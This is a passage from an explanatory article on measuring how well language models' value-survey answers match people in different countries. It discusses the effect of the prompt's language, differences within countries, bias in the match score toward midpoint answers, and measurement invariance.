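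The first prompt told the model, in the local language, to answer as a human. The second named the nationality in the local language, and the third named it in English. The researchers left a fourth condition, which gave no perspective, out of most of the analysis because the models kept switching between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4, for example, sometimes called leisure very important and sometimes said it was not at all important because an AI doesn't need any.

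For each question or Hofstede dimension, the researchers then correlated the models' answers with human scores across the 11 countries. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models' answers rose and fell from country to country exactly as people's do.

| Prompt | Hofstede dimensions | World Values Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, nationality named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
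| English, nationality named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming the nationality did, but the changes it produced matched human differences less closely. Naming the nationality worked better in English than in the local language. Some of the imitations were crude. For example, when answering as a Dutch person, Gemini described an ideal job organising bike tours past windmills and tulip fields.

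*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) reports a more favourable result for prompting in the survey's language, which brought models' answers closer to people's than English did in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote out what percentage they would give each answer to 144 World Values Survey questions, and the researchers compared these percentages with the distribution of human answers.

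The gains were small. The average match with China rose from 0.812 to 0.837 in Chinese, and the match with Germany rose from 0.841 to 0.861 in German. Naming the country in an English prompt had almost the same effect, and doing both worked better than doing either alone. Even in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1's match with China was 0.850, compared with 0.897 for the United States in English.

If a model spreads its percentages more evenly in Chinese, its answers may move closer to those of nearly every country, which would improve the match with China without reflecting anything specifically Chinese. Liu and colleagues' main results can't rule this out because they compare each language only with its own countries. Bulté and Terryn also publish correlations between the answers in each prompt language and those of people in every country, calculated over up to 23 questions. These can be used to check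 whether the answers in a language match its own countries better than others.

| Country and language | Match with its people, English prompt | Match with its people, own language | Match with Germans, own language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Arabic | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| China, Chinese | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| India, Hindi | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Iran, Persian | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Turkey, Turkish | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
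| Russia, Russian | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.76 |

For eight of the ten countries paired with a language other than English, using the local language brought the models' answers closer to those of the country's people. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues. But the models' answers in Arabic still resembled German answers far more than Egyptian ones. Arabic also brought them closer to Iranians (0.36) and Turks (0.33) than to Egyptians (0.26), so the shift wasn't specific to Egypt. The Egyptian figures are less certain than the others because interviewers there didn't ask four of the 23 questions, all four about sex.

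In other comparisons from 2026, changing the language also changed models' answers without reproducing the differences between countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, gave GPT-4o-mini official survey questions on moral issues in the languages used in each country. Its answers varied with the language but matched people's answers best in Western countries. It condemned bribery, tax cheating and similar acts almost equally in every language, and the gaps between Western and other countries were smaller in its answers than among people. The study tested only this one small model.

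Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, had models simulate population groups in 59 countries. The simulations were more accurate for wealthier countries. Native-language prompts generally improved accuracy, though this depended on the model. Higher average accuracy didn't always mean smaller gaps between countries. Kabir and colleagues found that the answer format can determine whether English or German prompts produce answers closer to those of German respondents.

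### How much a country says about its people

A national average also doesn't show differences within the country. Wightman and colleagues compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 individual respondents in 30 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average match differed by 0.09 between Sweden, where it was highest, and Bulgaria, where it was lowest. Across the whole sample, it differed by 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims, and by 0.04 between people who felt financially comfortable and those who struggled most. More educated people matched the models better.

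People in Sweden and Bulgaria might answer differently only because the two populations differ in education, income and religious belief. The researchers tested this by reweighting the respondents so that every country had about the same social make-up. The gaps between countries hardly shrank, so country matters separately from the 15 social characteristics they measured.

They then tried to predict how well each person matched a model. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation, depending on the model, and the 15 characteristics together explained about as much or less. The best predictions used both but explained only 28% to 43%, so a model that matches the Swedish average may still match an individual Swede poorly.

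How much country appears to explain depends on which questions a researcher chooses. For most models, country explained much less on 21 questions about basic personal values than on the full set, which also covers current social and political issues.

The score also rewards cautious answers. On a five-point item, a model that always chooses 3 is never more than two points from anyone, so its match can't fall below 0.6. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average match (0.745) and tended to choose the midpoint. Wightman and colleagues found that the strength of people's answers doesn't explain the main results, but it may explain part of the pattern for this model. Any comparison with people should include the score of an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint.

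### The same averages with different beliefs

Very different combinations of beliefs can produce the same averages, as in this invented example of 100 people and 100 model-simulated respondents.

| View | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Religious, against abortion | 50 | 25 |
| Religious, accepts abortion | 0 | 25 |
| Not religious, against abortion | 0 | 25 |
| Not religious, accepts abortion | 50 | 25 |

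Half of the people and half of the simulated respondents are religious, and half of each group accepts abortion, so the averages match exactly. Among the people, you can tell someone's view on abortion from whether they are religious, but among the simulated respondents the two are unrelated. If the researcher used the simulation to predict how a religious revival would change opinion on abortion, the prediction would be wrong.

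Nguyen and Ahmad cite two studies that found related problems in practice. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) showed that generated survey answers can match population averages but still be unreliable for statistical inference. Abdurahman and colleagues (2024) found that models' answers vary too little and don't reproduce the relationships between psychological traits seen in people. Libovický's self-correlation distances are consistent with these findings.

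The cultural map has the same problem. Its weights reflect how the ten items vary together across countries. If tolerance of homosexuality and willingness to sign petitions rise together from country to country, a single self-expression score summarises both. But training may have affected a model's answer to one of these items and not the other. The formula would still give the model a position on the map, but that position would not summarise a general outlook.

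### Whether the human scores are comparable

All these comparisons depend on the human scores meaning the same thing in every country, and they may not, because even the official translations of a question can differ in meaning. The World Values Survey asks in English whether casual sex is justifiable. According to Bulté and Terryn, the German version refers to fleeting relationships with frequently changing partners, and the Arabic version to sex outside marriage. Someone who accepts sex before marriage but objects to casual affairs would answer the German and Arabic versions differently.

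Alemán and Woods (2016) tested the survey's value scales for measurement invariance across countries. According to Wightman and colleagues' summary, the scales lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies, so a long distance between Finland and Jordan may not reflect a difference in how strongly the two countries hold one shared value. Boris Sokolov (2018) made a similar criticism of the index of emancipative values, which Christian Welzel developed from the same survey.

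Welzel and Inglehart rejected this kind of test. They argued that a national average can be meaningful even if the items correlate weakly among individuals within a country, and that the real test is whether national scores relate to outside facts, such as the strength of democracy, in the way theory predicts. Welzel and colleagues later added that a scale can fail the invariance test simply because answers hardly vary within a country. If nearly everyone says that homosexuality is never justifiable, for example, answers to that item can't correlate strongly with anything else.

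Their defence is reasonable for broad patterns across many countries but weaker for a claim about one country. National scores can track democracy closely overall even if several of them are wrong by half a unit, and a claim that a model is nearest to Finland depends on individual scores.

In any case, the defence doesn't carry over to models, because it relies on averages over whole populations and on known links between those averages and the outside world. Repeated replies from one model are not a population, and Song and colleagues found only weak links between models' questionnaire scores and their other behaviour. If the critics are right, the human survey data are also least reliable for countries such as Jordan and Libya, whose large distances from the models support much of the claim of Western bias.

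Comparing answers item by item avoids assuming that ten questions form one scale. If a model rates abortion at 8 and a country's people average 2 on the same officially worded question, the gap doesn't depend on the map's weights, although differences in translation and scale use can still affect it. Switching to another survey only partly helps, because Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) found metric invariance for the European Social Survey's basic-values questions, but comparing averages requires scalar invariance.
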